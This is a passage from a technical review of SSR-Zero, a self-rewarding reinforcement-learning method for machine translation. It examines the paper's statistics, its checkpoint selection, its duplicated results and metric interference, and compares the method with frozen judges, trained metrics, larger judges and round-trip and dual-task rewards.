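The annotators preferred SSR-Zero-7B in both directions, with the larger gap into Chinese, as the metrics did. Yang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the gains on the metrics are real. They do not report a significance test, but their standard deviations allow a rough one. Into Chinese, these were 0.90 for SSR-Zero-7B and 1.00 for the Instruct model. If each model has 200 independent ratings, the standard error of the gap is:

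$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.90^2 + 1.00^2}{200}} \approx 0.095$$

The gap is therefore 1.5 standard errors for translation into Chinese and, by the same calculation, 1.1 for translation into English. Both are below the two or so that researchers usually want before they rule out chance. Pooling the two directions gives 1.9, which is borderline.

The calculation probably understates the evidence for a difference a little. Both models translated the same sentences, and some sentences are hard for any model, so comparing the two translations sentence by sentence would remove some of the noise. If the two models' ratings had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the gap would be 2.2 standard errors for translation into Chinese and 1.6 for translation into English. The paper does not include the figures needed for that comparison or the rate at which the annotators agreed.

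Judging by the human ratings, SSR-Zero-7B is probably slightly better than the Instruct model. A study that didn't pair the two models' ratings by sentence would need about 670 sentences into Chinese and 1,240 into English to have an 80% chance of detecting differences of this size. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they rely heavily on automatic metrics and call for a larger human evaluation.

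### Leading systems in 2026

The commercial models in the comparison all date from 2024, so SSR-Zero-7B's lead over GPT-4o into Chinese doesn't show how it compares with current systems. The newest WMT campaign, in 2026, included a human evaluation. LLM Reference's *Best LLM for translation* (2026) lists average ranks from it across language pairs, where lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro averages 4.8, Alibaba's translation model Qwen-MT-Lumen 6.8 and GPT-5.5 8.6. The open models Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B average 22 and 35.1, and Qwen3.5-9B averages 41.5. Newer flagship models such as Claude Fable 5.2 have no WMT26 score.

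The list does not include SSR-Zero, a seven-billion-parameter model built on Qwen2.5. The listed Qwen model closest to it in size, Qwen3.5-9B, is from a much later generation, so SSR-Zero would be unlikely to rank near the top. However, the ranks average over many languages that small models handle poorly, and the gap to the top models may be smaller for translation between English and Chinese.

The automatic ranking in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) covers the same campaign and gives a similar order, with GPT-5.5 and Lumen near the top and small open models near the bottom. Human-edited translations come first, with an average rank of 1.3, while human translations written from scratch fall in the middle, at 13.3. Only human judgements can show whether the metric ranks the from-scratch translations fairly.

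The older test sets have also become easy. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark the errors of one strong system on the 2024 and 2026 WMT test sets. For translation into Chinese, 14.4% of segments in the 2024 set had at least one major error, compared with 18.1% in the 2026 set. Across nine languages, the shares were 15.8% and 24.0%. They call the 2024 set "nearly solved" for high-resource languages, which have plenty of training text. They add that when real errors are rare, differences in XCOMET scores depend more on which words the metric tends to score higher.

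They also compared metrics with human labels on 24,000 translated segments in ten languages. Counting ties, a smaller version of XCOMET agreed with the humans on 44.9% of pairs, barely more than the 43.7% for a variant of BLEU. A language model used as a judge agreed on about 51%. SSR-Zero's results would be more convincing if they came from a newer test set scored by a language model other than SSR-Zero itself.

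### New skill or latent ability

A model can improve at translation by learning something new or by more reliably using what it already knew. The second is called elicitation. The easiest way to test for elicitation is few-shot prompting, which adds example translations to the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Yang and colleagues tried this on the base model and reported XCOMET scores averaged over the three test sets.

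| Model and prompt | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 79.52 | 79.06 |
| Base model, 1 example | 89.39 | 84.37 |
| Base model, 5 examples | 89.29 | 84.82 |
| Base model, 10 examples | 89.36 | 84.75 |
| Instruct model | 90.19 | 86.31 |
| SSR-Zero-7B, no examples | 92.64 | 90.01 |

A single example closes much of the distance between the base model and SSR-Zero-7B:

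$$\frac{89.39 - 79.52}{92.64 - 79.52} \approx 75\% \qquad \frac{84.37 - 79.06}{90.01 - 79.06} \approx 48\%$$

One sentence pair can show a model what kind of answer the prompt calls for, but it cannot teach the model Chinese. So about three quarters of the gain into English, and about half of the gain into Chinese, comes from ability the base model already had, which a better prompt brings out.

Yang and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to latent ability too. They argue that the base model is "not inherently weak in capability, but rather unaligned", and that its own judgements are good enough to bring the ability out. They also stress that few-shot prompting cannot reproduce the gains. It stops helping after about one example, and SSR-Zero-7B still scores 3.3 points higher when translating into English and 5.2 points higher into Chinese. Both claims can be true only if training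 brings out abilities that examples in a prompt do not.

That is plausible, because prompting is a weak way to find out what a model can do. An example in the prompt shows the model the task, but does not stop it from choosing a clumsy word or losing track of who did what. Training can make these mistakes rarer without teaching the model any Chinese. SSR-Zero's training also gives the model no outside information about what words mean. Its scores for translation into English levelled off after about 200 steps, or two passes through the data, which is quick for learning a new skill.

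The paper's two examples of improved translations correct errors of meaning, so they seem to go beyond tidier formatting. The base model translated 创新高了 as "Innovations peaked", because it mistook part of the phrase for the word for innovation. SSR-Zero-7B wrote "It set a new record". In another sentence, about a woman possessed by a queen, the base model wrongly made the speaker the one who always goes to a certain room, and SSR-Zero-7B corrected this. But the base model may well get these sentences right on another attempt. If so, training only made the correct translations more likely.

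One could test whether training did more than this by giving the untrained model an example in the prompt and 16 attempts at each test sentence, then keeping the translation it scores highest. If those translations were as good as SSR-Zero-7B's, training would have done little more than make that selection unnecessary. If SSR-Zero-7B were still clearly better, elicitation would be a weaker explanation. Yang and colleagues do not report this test.

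Part of the gain may not have needed the model's judgements, because an example in the prompt and the reward for correct tags each set the format of the answer. Yang and colleagues tested only Qwen models and say it is unclear whether the method would work on others, such as Llama. If the method works by drawing out ability the model already has, the result should depend heavily on how well the base model can translate before training.

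### Languages outside the training data

Yang and colleagues also tested whether SSR-Zero-7B's improvement in translating between English and Chinese carried over to other languages. The model had trained only on English and Chinese source sentences. They tested it on 33 languages from FLORES-200 and again compared it with the Instruct model, using XCOMET.

| Direction | Instruct | SSR-Zero-7B | Change |
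|---|---|---|---|
| English to other languages | 50.7 | 53.6 | +2.9 |
| Other languages to English | 79.0 | 78.9 | −0.1 |
| Chinese to other languages | 50.7 | 52.2 | +1.5 |
| Other languages to Chinese | 69.9 | 71.1 | +1.2 |
| Neither English nor Chinese | 38.9 | 42.2 | +3.3 |
| All | 41.7 | 44.9 | +3.2 |

The average gain of 3.2 points comes mostly from pairs without English or Chinese, because they make up most of the 1,056 directions. Yang and colleagues attribute the transfer to representations shared across languages and to standards of quality that apply in any language. We would expect much the same transfer if training drew out abilities the model already had, since translating carefully is useful in every language. Translation into English did not improve, perhaps because the Instruct model already did it well.

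The paper also lists 21 directions that it calls representative, and SSR-Zero-7B is better in all of them. Some gains are large, such as English to Japanese, which rose from 67.5 to 78.5, and Chinese to Korean, which rose from 56.8 to 68.4. However, these directions are not typical. The five out of Chinese gained 9.0 points on average, compared with 1.5 for all directions out of Chinese, so the others must have gained almost nothing overall, and some probably got worse. Translation into English improved for all four listed languages, but the average for all languages fell slightly, so some of the unlisted ones got worse.

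The listed languages are mostly major ones, such as German, Spanish, Japanese and Russian. This suggests that self-reward transfers best to languages the base model already knows well, although the paper does not break down its results to show this. The comparison is with the Instruct model, so some of the difference may also come from how Alibaba trained it.

### Kazakh and Gujarati

The strongest claim for self-reward concerns low-resource languages, where it would be most useful because human translations are scarce. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 sentences each for Kazakh and Gujarati, and tested it on about 2,000 each.

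| Direction | COMETKiwi, before and after | XCOMET, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| English to Kazakh | 16.26 → 79.05 | 10.25 → 59.06 |
| English to Gujarati | 15.01 → 23.47 | 21.78 → 29.30 |
| Kazakh to English | 58.50 → 70.68 | 26.18 → 30.81 |
| Gujarati to English | 48.02 → 68.31 | 44.01 → 53.84 |

The paper reports an average COMETKiwi gain of 227% for translation out of English, but Kazakh accounts for 88% of that gain. Translations into Gujarati were poor both before and after training.

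The Kazakh result is hard to believe as it stands. The trained model's COMETKiwi score for translation into Kazakh is almost the same as its score into Chinese on WMT23 (79.69), although Qwen2.5-7B should be far better at Chinese. The model also scores higher into Kazakh than out of it on both metrics. Models are usually better at understanding a language they are weak in than at writing it, and the Gujarati scores fit that pattern.

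One possible but unconfirmed explanation is that the model often wrote in another language, such as Russian, and the metrics did not penalise this. Trained metrics can miss a wrong language, and SSR-Zero's judge would penalise one only if it recognised Kazakh. The XCOMET score is some evidence against this explanation, since XCOMET compared the output with Kazakh references and the score still rose by 49 points.

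Another possible explanation, an innocent one, is that the base model knew a fair amount of Kazakh but failed to use it when asked, perhaps by answering in a different language, and training corrected that. The jump would then be an extreme case of elicitation. A language identification program could easily separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such check. WMT added Kazakh to its 2026 translation task, according to WMT (2026), and people judge the systems there, so a similar model could now be tested properly.

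Kocmi and colleagues at the AI company Cohere trained a translation model partly by reinforcement learning on a language model's scores. This improved some aspects of the translations but made them worse in a few low-resource languages, which the team attributes to the scoring model being weak in those languages. They needed a further round of training on preferred and rejected translations to correct this. The problem is worse for SSR-Zero, whose judge is no better at Kazakh or Gujarati than its translator.

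Apart from the large gain in translation into Kazakh, SSR-Zero-7B's gains over the Instruct model in these languages are modest. It leads by 4.1 COMETKiwi points into Gujarati, 1.4 from Gujarati and 2.6 from Kazakh. On XCOMET, the two models score almost the same from Kazakh to English, at 30.81 and 30.80.

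## Self-scoring compared with other judges and trained metrics

To test whether self-reward was a good choice of reward, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B several more times on the same sentences and with the same settings, changing only the source of the score. SSR-Zero-7B's lead over the base and Instruct models does not answer this question, because another judge might have done just as well.

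### The same training with different rewards

SSR-Zero tested two kinds of replacement for the self-reward: a trained metric (COMET or the 2022 version of COMETKiwi) and a frozen judge (Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) given the same prompt as the self-judge. The scores below are averages over the three test sets and the two test metrics, as before. The table leaves out COMET on its own because its published figures are unusable (see below).

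| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No training (base model) | 73.97 | 75.29 |
| Frozen Qwen2.5-7B | 86.75 | 83.96 |
| Frozen Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.12 | 84.24 |
| Self-reward (SSR-Zero-7B) | 87.37 | 86.39 |
| COMETKiwi | 87.90 | 86.75 |
| Self-reward plus COMET (SSR-X-Zero-7B) | 88.00 | 87.19 |

Training on scores from the frozen Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest judge in the table, produced 95% of SSR-Zero-7B's gain in translation into English and 78% of its gain into Chinese. This fits the idea that training mainly draws out ability the model already has, which may require only a mediocre judge.

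Training on the frozen judge's scores also produced a better translator than the judge itself. The base model's best XCOMET scores with examples in its prompt were 89.39 into English and 84.82 into Chinese, while the model trained on its judgements reached 91.80 and 88.07. So a judge can be useful without translating especially well, at least at this level of quality.

The smaller gaps in the table are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues report one run for each reward, and two runs with the same reward can get noticeably different scores because the sampled translations differ. Without repeat runs, the size of this variation is unknown. A gap of half a point, such as the one between self-reward and COMETKiwi, could easily disappear or reverse in a second run.

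The way the team chose its final models adds to the uncertainty. In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues say that they saved the model every 20 steps and reported the copy with the best average XCOMET and COMETKiwi scores on the test sets. The published version omits this statement but has the same scores. A run of about 410 steps gives some 20 copies, so each result is probably the best of about 20 attempts at the test. This inflates the scores of every trained model, especially where scores peak and then fall, as SSR-Zero-7B's did for translation into Chinese after about 300 steps. Choosing the copy on a separate set of sentences would have avoided the problem.

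### A live judge against a frozen copy of itself

Yang and colleagues call the frozen Qwen2.5-7B an external judge, but SSR-Zero-7B started from the same model. Both runs therefore have the same judge at the first training step. The comparison is between letting that judge change along with the translator, as SSR-Zero does, and keeping it frozen.

The live judge did better by 0.6 points into English and 2.4 into Chinese. It led on both metrics for every test set and direction, although the smallest of the 12 leads was only 0.01. Yang and colleagues suggest that learning to translate may also have made the model a better judge.

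That may be right, but a live judge may only have learned to give usable answers, without getting any better at telling good translations from bad ones. The base model has had no training in following instructions, so it may often answer the judging prompt badly, for instance by giving no clear score or by ignoring the rule about irrelevant content. The translation prompt opens with the same instructions and asks for the same answer tags, so training on translation could also teach the judge to follow them.

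The result for the frozen Instruct model is some evidence that unusable answers were not the main problem. That model could follow instructions from the start, so it should otherwise have closed more of the gap to the live judge. Training on its scores gave only 0.4 points more into English and 0.3 more into Chinese than training on the base model's scores.

Two further experiments would help settle the matter. The first would have the model score a set of human-rated translations before and after training, to see which scores agree better with the human ratings. Yang and colleagues leave this kind of measurement to future work. The second would use the finished SSR-Zero-7B as a frozen judge to train a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B. If SSR-Zero-7B's judgement improved during training, the fresh copy should translate better than one trained on the original judge's scores. Mathematics allows a stricter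 comparison of live and frozen judges, because a program can check the answers.

### Duplicated results

Besides the COMET scores that match Gemini 1.5 Pro's, the 12 scores for the frozen Instruct judge are also duplicated: they are the same whether or not its prompt included a reference translation. Both duplications appear in Yang and colleagues' first version, from May 2025, and in the conference version of July 2026, so the missing results can't be recovered from the earlier version.

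The COMET figures probably belong to Gemini. They include an XCOMET score of 97.32 for FLORES-200 translations into English. Every other trained version of Qwen2.5-7B in the experiment scored between 96.19 and 96.70 on that test, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 97.68. A score of 97.32 would be surprising for a seven-billion-parameter model but normal for a large commercial one.

Without a result for COMET alone, the paper's conclusion that trained metrics make better rewards than self-reward depends only on COMETKiwi. The paper also concludes that COMET and COMETKiwi work about equally well as rewards, and so that a trained metric gains little from a reference, but there is no longer any evidence for either claim.

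The third conclusion is that self-reward and COMET complement each other. SSR-X-Zero-7B, which combines them, has the highest scores, but the self-reward added nothing if COMET alone would have done as well. Even the printed scores for COMET alone, 87.76 and 87.04, are only 0.2 points below SSR-X-Zero-7B's.

The duplicated Instruct scores could come from the run with references or the run without. The 87.12 and 84.24 in the table above may therefore belong to a judge that was given a human translation. That possibility also weakens the argument about unusable answers.

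### Reference translations in the judge's prompt

Yang and colleagues also tried giving the judge the other half of each training pair as a reference translation. Usable results are available for the frozen Qwen2.5-7B and the live judge.

| Judge | Chinese to English, without and with reference | English to Chinese, without and with reference |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Qwen2.5-7B | 86.75 → 87.19 | 83.96 → 85.01 |
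| Live (SSR-Zero-7B) | 87.37 → 87.73 | 86.39 → 85.25 |

Giving the judge a reference translation helped in three cases, but with the live judge it lowered the average score for translation into Chinese by 1.1 points, and all six scores in that average fell. This is odd, because a human translation ought to make judging easier.

Faulty references may partly explain why the live judge got worse. Yang and colleagues list the faults of such data, including pairs that differ in meaning, and a judge that relies on a faulty reference will mark down good translations. But faulty references can't be the whole explanation, because the frozen judge used the same references and improved by about the same amount.

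Perhaps a reference helps a weak judge but limits a better one. With a reference in the prompt, the judge can check how closely a translation matches it. Its scores then depend more on the reference and less on its own skill, so the live and frozen judges should give similar results. This was true for translation into Chinese, where the gap between them shrank from 2.4 points to 0.2. For translation into English, the gap hardly changed, and the reference helped both judges by about the same amount. Each setup was run only once, so chance is also a serious possibility.

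Either way, leaving out references seems to have cost SSR-Zero little.

### Rewards and tests from the same family

Yang and colleagues tested with COMETKiwi-XXL and XCOMET, which belong to the same family as COMET and COMETKiwi. COMETKiwi-XXL is a larger version of the COMETKiwi used as a reward. These metrics learned from similar human ratings, so they are likely to share some mistakes. A model trained on one of them can learn to exploit those mistakes, and doing so will also raise its score on a related test metric.

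Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*. In one experiment, a translation model wrote 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence, and the researchers used COMET to select the one that agreed best with the others. The selected translations scored 88.38 on COMET, compared with 87.22 for the model's ordinary output. COMETKiwi and XCOMET scores also rose by about 0.7 points each. But BLEU fell from 44.46 to 40.21, chrF fell by 3.5 points, and BLEURT, a trained metric outside the COMET family, fell slightly.

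This does not prove that the picks were worse, since BLEU and chrF penalise good paraphrases, and Google's MetricX also scored the picks higher. Human judgements are better evidence. At WMT 2024, automatic metrics ranked a system that used COMET to pick its output first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not. Pombal and colleagues conclude that testing with a different but related metric can be as misleading as testing with the reward itself.

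They expect the effect to be weaker when a metric is used in training than when it picks the output directly. To test the effect in training, they used metrics to select 80,000 examples from a pool of ten million and trained small models on them. Each metric used for selection gave its highest score to the model trained on the examples it had selected. But the other metrics usually also scored these models above one trained on random examples, so a large part of the improvement was real. They did not test reinforcement learning, which pushes a model towards high scores more directly than selecting its training examples does.

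The same pattern appears in the SSR-Zero results when the two test metrics are considered separately. Each figure below is an average over the three test sets.

| Reward | COMETKiwi-XXL, into English | XCOMET-XXL, into English | COMETKiwi-XXL, into Chinese | XCOMET-XXL, into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reward | 82.10 | 92.64 | 82.76 | 90.01 |
| COMETKiwi | 83.35 | 92.44 | 83.86 | 89.64 |
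| Self-reward plus COMET | 83.34 | 92.65 | 83.62 | 90.76 |

The model trained with COMETKiwi as its reward scores higher than SSR-Zero-7B only on COMETKiwi-XXL, a larger version of the same metric. SSR-Zero-7B scores higher on XCOMET on all three test sets in both directions, by 0.2 points into English and 0.4 into Chinese. These margins are small and might not hold in a second run, but XCOMET is related to COMETKiwi, so any bias should favour the COMETKiwi-trained model. The paper's finding that trained metrics are better rewards than self-reward therefore depends on the COMETKiwi-XXL scores alone. A fairer reading is that the two rewards did about equally well.

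SSR-X-Zero-7B's advantage over SSR-Zero-7B also shrinks. For translation into English, it is 1.2 points on COMETKiwi-XXL and 0.01 on XCOMET. For translation into Chinese, it is 0.8 or 0.9 points on both metrics, so adding COMET may have helped in that direction.

Neither the live-judge run nor the frozen-judge run used a trained metric as its reward, so the comparison between them is not skewed by a reward related to the evaluation metrics. But language models used as judges also cause interference, in which optimising for a judge's score makes that score a less reliable measure of quality. When Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, a seven-billion-parameter judge, to pick translations into English, its own average score rose from 3.54 to 4.06 while COMET's fell from 81.58 to 80.78. For the same reason, SSR-Zero's rising self-reward would be poor evidence of quality even if the model did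 not favour its own translations.

Evaluating translations with separate metrics and human ratings can reduce the problem. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) used one COMETKiwi model only to select translations, then tested them with five other metrics, including BLEU and MetricX, and with human ratings for English to Japanese. Yang and colleagues collected human ratings, but not for the model trained on COMETKiwi.

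### A quality-estimation reward with an independent test

Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, provide a better test of what a model can learn from a trained metric. They used GRPO to train the 600-million and 1.3-billion-parameter versions of NLLB-200, a family of small models built to translate between 200 languages. They trained on about 1,000 English sentences without translations. The reward was the average of the scores from COMETKiwi and LaBSE. LaBSE measures how close two sentences in different languages are in meaning.

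The main test was chrF++, which is unrelated to either part of the reward. Scores rose for all 13 target languages in the main experiment. Traditional Chinese gained the most, 5.0 points with the larger model. NLLB-200 is known to confuse traditional and simplified characters, so some of that gain may come from using the right script.

Most of the other gains were too small for people to notice. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues showed annotators 50 pairs of translations in each of four languages, without telling them which came from the trained model. The annotators preferred the trained model's translation in 68% of the traditional Chinese pairs and the original model's in 8%. They had no clear preference in Turkish, Bengali or Polish, where the gains were between 0.4 and 2.0 points.

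In the paper's own figures, leaving out traditional Chinese, the larger model tended to gain more in languages it already translated better, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between original score and gain. Swahili, with the highest original score, gained 2.3 points, while Yoruba, with one of the lowest, gained 0.1. This conflicts with the paper's claim that gains were largest where the original model was weakest, which would make the method ideal for low-resource languages. A trained metric may be unreliable in languages that were rare in its training data, as a self-judge is likely to be.

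Longer training could also ruin translation quality. Tibetan gained 3.0 points in a run of about 3,000 steps with the smaller model, but its chrF++ score fell below 2 in a run of 10,000 steps. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues blame GRPO, which magnifies tiny differences between nearly equal rewards. SSR-Zero has the same weakness, but its run was much shorter.

These results show that, at least in the best case, a quality-estimation reward can produce gains that also show up on an unrelated measure and in human readers' judgements. They don't compare COMETKiwi with self-reward, because NLLB-200 is purely a translation model and can't be prompted to judge.

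### Larger external judges

Both external judges in the SSR-Zero experiment had seven billion parameters. Developers who can afford it usually choose a much larger one. In *Deep Reasoning Translation via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Meng and Zhou (2025) used DeepSeek-V3, which has hundreds of billions of parameters, as the judge when training DeepTrans-7B to translate literature from English to Chinese. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,000 translations by DeepSeek-R1. The reinforcement learning then used only the English sentences, most of which contained metaphors or similes.

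DeepSeek-V3 scored each translation from 0 to 100 and the reasoning before it from 0 to 2. Without the reasoning score, the model being trained soon stopped reasoning, and its translations were significantly worse on every measure. Setting a minimum length for the reasoning did not help, because the model filled it with stock phrases. SSR-Zero-7B also ended up using a stock sentence of this kind, which nothing in its reward discouraged.

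On 400 literary test sentences, GPT-4o's average score for the translations rose from 66.21 to 75.38 after training. GPT-4o was a different judge from DeepSeek-V3 but used the same scoring prompt, so the test would reward many of the same habits. With a more general prompt, GPT-4o's score rose from 81.53 to 88.84. The COMETKiwi score rose only from 70.36 to 71.82. Wang and colleagues consider COMETKiwi unreliable for literature, but they report no human ratings to show which measure is right. They also tested the model on two books, but all three of its GPT-4o scores are identical for both, which looks like another copying error.

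Halfway through training with the large model DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the model was translating into a classical literary style that modern Chinese readers would find out of place in most books. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias in DeepSeek-V3, which gave such translations high scores. The model later dropped the style when the judge used a 100-point or 5-point scale, but with a 3-point scale the style grew stronger. For example, the model translated "When one loves one's Art no service seems too hard" as a couplet with seven characters to a line, like a classical poem. Wang and colleagues suggest that a coarse scale hides small improvements, so the model can't learn to drop the style.

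In Yang and colleagues' main comparison, DeepTrans-7B averaged 85.64 into Chinese and SSR-Zero-7B averaged 86.39. This is weak evidence about the two judges, because DeepTrans-7B was trained on literature while the tests were mostly not literary, and the two models also had different starting points and prompts. The difference in compute is clearer. DeepTrans-7B took about 2,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, with half of the GPUs running the judge, while SSR-Zero-7B took about 136. Large judges remain popular. *ReflectMT* (2026), for example, uses DeepSeek-V3 to score a model's first translation, its criticism of that translation and its revision.

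A larger judge would not necessarily give a better reward. *GRRM* measured how often different judges put pairs of translations in the same order as human raters, counting a tie as wrong unless the humans also tied. For English to Chinese, Gemini-2.5-Pro was right 46% of the time when it scored translations one by one, compared with the 44% expected from guessing, and 65% of the time when it saw the candidates together. COMETKiwi-XXL, a far smaller model, was right 66% of the time. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) tested the original COMETKiwi, which has only 550 million parameters, on difficult pairs of translations. COMETKiwi did about as well as the two best language models on German and better than both on Chinese.

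Outside translation, *Grad2Reward* (2026) trained the same model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with different judges, ranging from the model itself to the much larger Qwen3-30B, unlike the SSR-Zero experiment. On four sets of medical, scientific and research questions, self-judging came close to the best external judge. This result may not carry over to translation, because the method turns judgements into rewards differently from SSR-Zero and answering medical questions is not much like translating.

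The missing experiment is to train Qwen2.5-7B on the same 13,130 sentences with a much stronger judge, such as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct or a current commercial model. The judge should score the candidates both separately and together, since this choice made a large difference in *GRRM*. If human raters found the resulting model no better than SSR-Zero-7B, there would be little reason to use the stronger judge. If they found it clearly better, the gap would measure how much a model loses by relying on its own judgement.

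## Rewards from translating back and from agreement between a model's outputs

SSR-Zero uses the model's score for a translation as the reward. A model can also produce a reward without judging anything. For a round-trip reward, the model translates its output back into the source language, and a program measures how much of the original text was recovered. For an agreement reward, the program compares many translations of one sentence and gives higher rewards to those most similar to the rest. Both methods only need the model to translate, so they also work with models that can only translate, such as NLLB-200.

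### There and back with one model

Attia and Fikri (2026), in *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same two sizes of NLLB-200 as Garcia-Estrada and colleagues did. They took 6,000 English sentences from a dataset with human translations and discarded the translations. Each sentence then went through four steps.

1. The model writes four translations in the target language, at a high temperature (1.8) so that they differ.
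2. The same model translates each of these back into English four times, which gives 16 recovered sentences.
3. A program measures the chrF++ overlap between each recovered sentence and the original. This is the reward.
4. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages and updates the weights.

The paper states that "the model is trained on the back-translation phase". Taken literally, this means the update makes good back-translations into English more probable and treats the translation into a language such as Central Aymara as a fixed input. If the four back-translations of one Aymara translation form a GRPO group, training never compares one Aymara translation with another, and the model is not penalised for dropping half the sentence. Translation into Aymara can then improve only indirectly, through the weights NLLB-200 uses for both directions.

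Indirect improvement does seem to happen. One of the paper's baselines uses no reward and trains the model to reproduce the original English from its own translation. This raised average chrF++ for translation out of English by 1.7 points with both models, more than half the gain from the round-trip reward.

The table gives chrF++ scores for translation out of English, measured against human translations.

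| Target language | 600M, before | 600M, round trip | 600M, back-translation | 1.3B, before | 1.3B, round trip | 1.3B, back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Aymara | 24.38 | 28.13 | 27.34 | 26.01 | 28.73 | 28.61 |
| Wolof | 20.73 | 23.96 | 23.57 | 24.73 | 26.66 | 26.35 |
| Dyula | 18.03 | 22.50 | 20.13 | 18.24 | 22.97 | 20.89 |
| Friulian | 45.75 | 47.61 | 47.38 | 49.41 | 50.76 | 51.72 |
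| Bhojpuri | 43.07 | 43.97 | 45.36 | 44.31 | 44.77 | 47.23 |
| Russian | 48.80 | 52.79 | 53.31 | 50.10 | 55.16 | 55.46 |
| Average | 33.46 | 36.49 | 36.18 | 35.47 | 38.18 | 38.38 |

The averages given here for the untrained models are calculated from the rows of the paper's table. The paper reports higher averages (34.91 and 37.56), so it understates its gains.

Back-translation, the usual way to use untranslated text, starts from real text in the target language, has the model translate it into English, and trains the model to produce the real text from the machine's English. The round trip assumes less because it requires only English text, while back-translation requires text in Aymara or Wolof. Attia and Fikri instead argue that their method assumes less because back-translation needs a model that translates into English, but the round trip needs one too. Given the round trip's lighter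 data requirement, matching back-translation is a good result, and the averages are close. The largest differences are for Dyula, where the round trip leads by more than two points, and Bhojpuri, where it trails by 1.4 and 2.5.

Russian gained as much as the low-resource languages, which suggests that the method does more than fill gaps in knowledge of rare languages. The paper's examples suggest that it corrects lapses by a model that can already do better, as SSR-Zero also seems to do. Given "That's right. How is your family? how many of you are there?", the untrained model translated only the middle sentence into Russian, and in one Wolof example it repeated a single word over and over. After training, the model translated all three sentences into Russian and stopped repeating itself in the Wolof example.

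The gains depended on which overlap measure was used as the reward. Across six combinations of model and language, chrF++ raised scores by 2.47 points on average, BLEU by 1.60, and the two together by 2.41. Attia and Fikri think BLEU gives a weaker signal because poor translations yield few exact word matches. They also tried BLEURT, a trained metric, with the smaller model on Central Aymara. The recovered English scored higher and higher on BLEURT while the Aymara translations collapsed. Plain character overlap is a cruder measure, but a model must reproduce most of the original to score highly on it.

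chrF++ is both the reward and the main test, but the reward compares two English sentences, while the test compares the model's Aymara with a human translation. These gains are therefore more believable than the score of a model trained with COMETKiwi and tested with a larger version of it.

A round trip could still reward bad Aymara that happens to translate back well. To check for this, Attia and Fikri measured the probability of the translations under Goldfish, a family of small language models each trained on one language. The average log-probability rose in five languages, by 1.09 for Dyula and 0.14 to 0.27 for the others, and fell by 0.04 for Bhojpuri. So training probably did not produce gibberish. However, the check can't detect a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. For example, a trained model's translation into Russian turned "it's not a forest either" into "it's also a forest".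 The paper also has no ratings by speakers.

### Errors that cancel on the way back

Suppose a model produces four German versions of "She sat on the bank of the river", and the reward goes to the outward translation. To keep the arithmetic simple, the reward is twice the number of words shared by the original and the recovered sentence, divided by their combined length in words.

| Output | Fault | Recovered English | Reward | Advantage |
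|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sie saß am Flussufer. | none | She sat on the riverbank. | 0.62 | −0.48 |
| Sie saß auf der Bank des Flusses. | *Bank* means a bench or a financial bank | She sat on the bank of the river. | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| She sat on the bank of the river. | still in English | She sat on the bank of the river. | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Sie saß dort. | leaves out the river | She sat there. | 0.36 | −1.41 |

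The omission rightly gets the lowest reward, but training would discourage the only correct translation and encourage the wrong word and the untranslated copy. chrF++ would penalize "riverbank" less, because the word shares most of its characters with "river" and "bank", but a perfect recovery would still score higher.

A language identification program can catch the copy. The wrong word is harder to catch, because the model makes the mistake when translating and reverses it when translating back. Training the return direction could make this worse, because the better the model becomes at guessing the original from its own flawed translations, the more reward those translations receive. Attia and Fikri use a KL penalty, but they refresh the reference model every 16 steps, so the penalty slows the drift but doesn't keep the model close to its starting point. Freezing the return translator,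 as the chemistry study *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* did, would prevent new errors of this kind but leave the ones the model already makes.

### Dual-task rewards

*DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite failure, in which a correct translation loses reward. A model translates "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into good German, with *schnelle* for "quick". When it translates the German back into English, it renders *schnelle* as "fast". If BLEU is used to measure how closely the result matches the original sentence, that one synonym lowers the reward from 100 to about 75.

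DuPO generalises the round trip to a "dual task", which recovers part of the input from the output. If the first task is to add A and B, the dual task is to find B given A and the sum. The whole question cannot be recovered from its answer alone, since countless questions have the answer 8. Hiding one number works well in mathematics because the recovered number is either right or wrong. In one experiment, a model trained this way reached about 35% accuracy, nearly the same as one trained with the true answers. Translation lacks this advantage because a recovered sentence can be worded in several correct ways.

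The translation results are still good. She and colleagues trained ByteDance's Seed-X-7B-Instruct on 1,000 prompts in each of 28 languages, with BLEU on the recovered text as the reward. Over 756 translation directions, COMET rose from 87.0 to 89.1, BLEURT from 72.6 to 74.6 and BLEU from 28.8 to 30.3. This is a harder test than SSR-Zero's because Seed-X was already a strong translator that followed instructions, so it had less to gain from learning the format. However, the team also collected 7,000 translated examples from the development set of FLORES-200, and the evaluation sentences came from the test set of the same benchmark, so the round-trip reward may not explain all of the improvement.

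Human experts rated the trained model 3.67 out of 4 on a set of difficult texts, compared with 3.66 for GPT-4o and 3.44 for Google Translate. They did not rate Seed-X before training, so these ratings don't show how much DuPO contributed.

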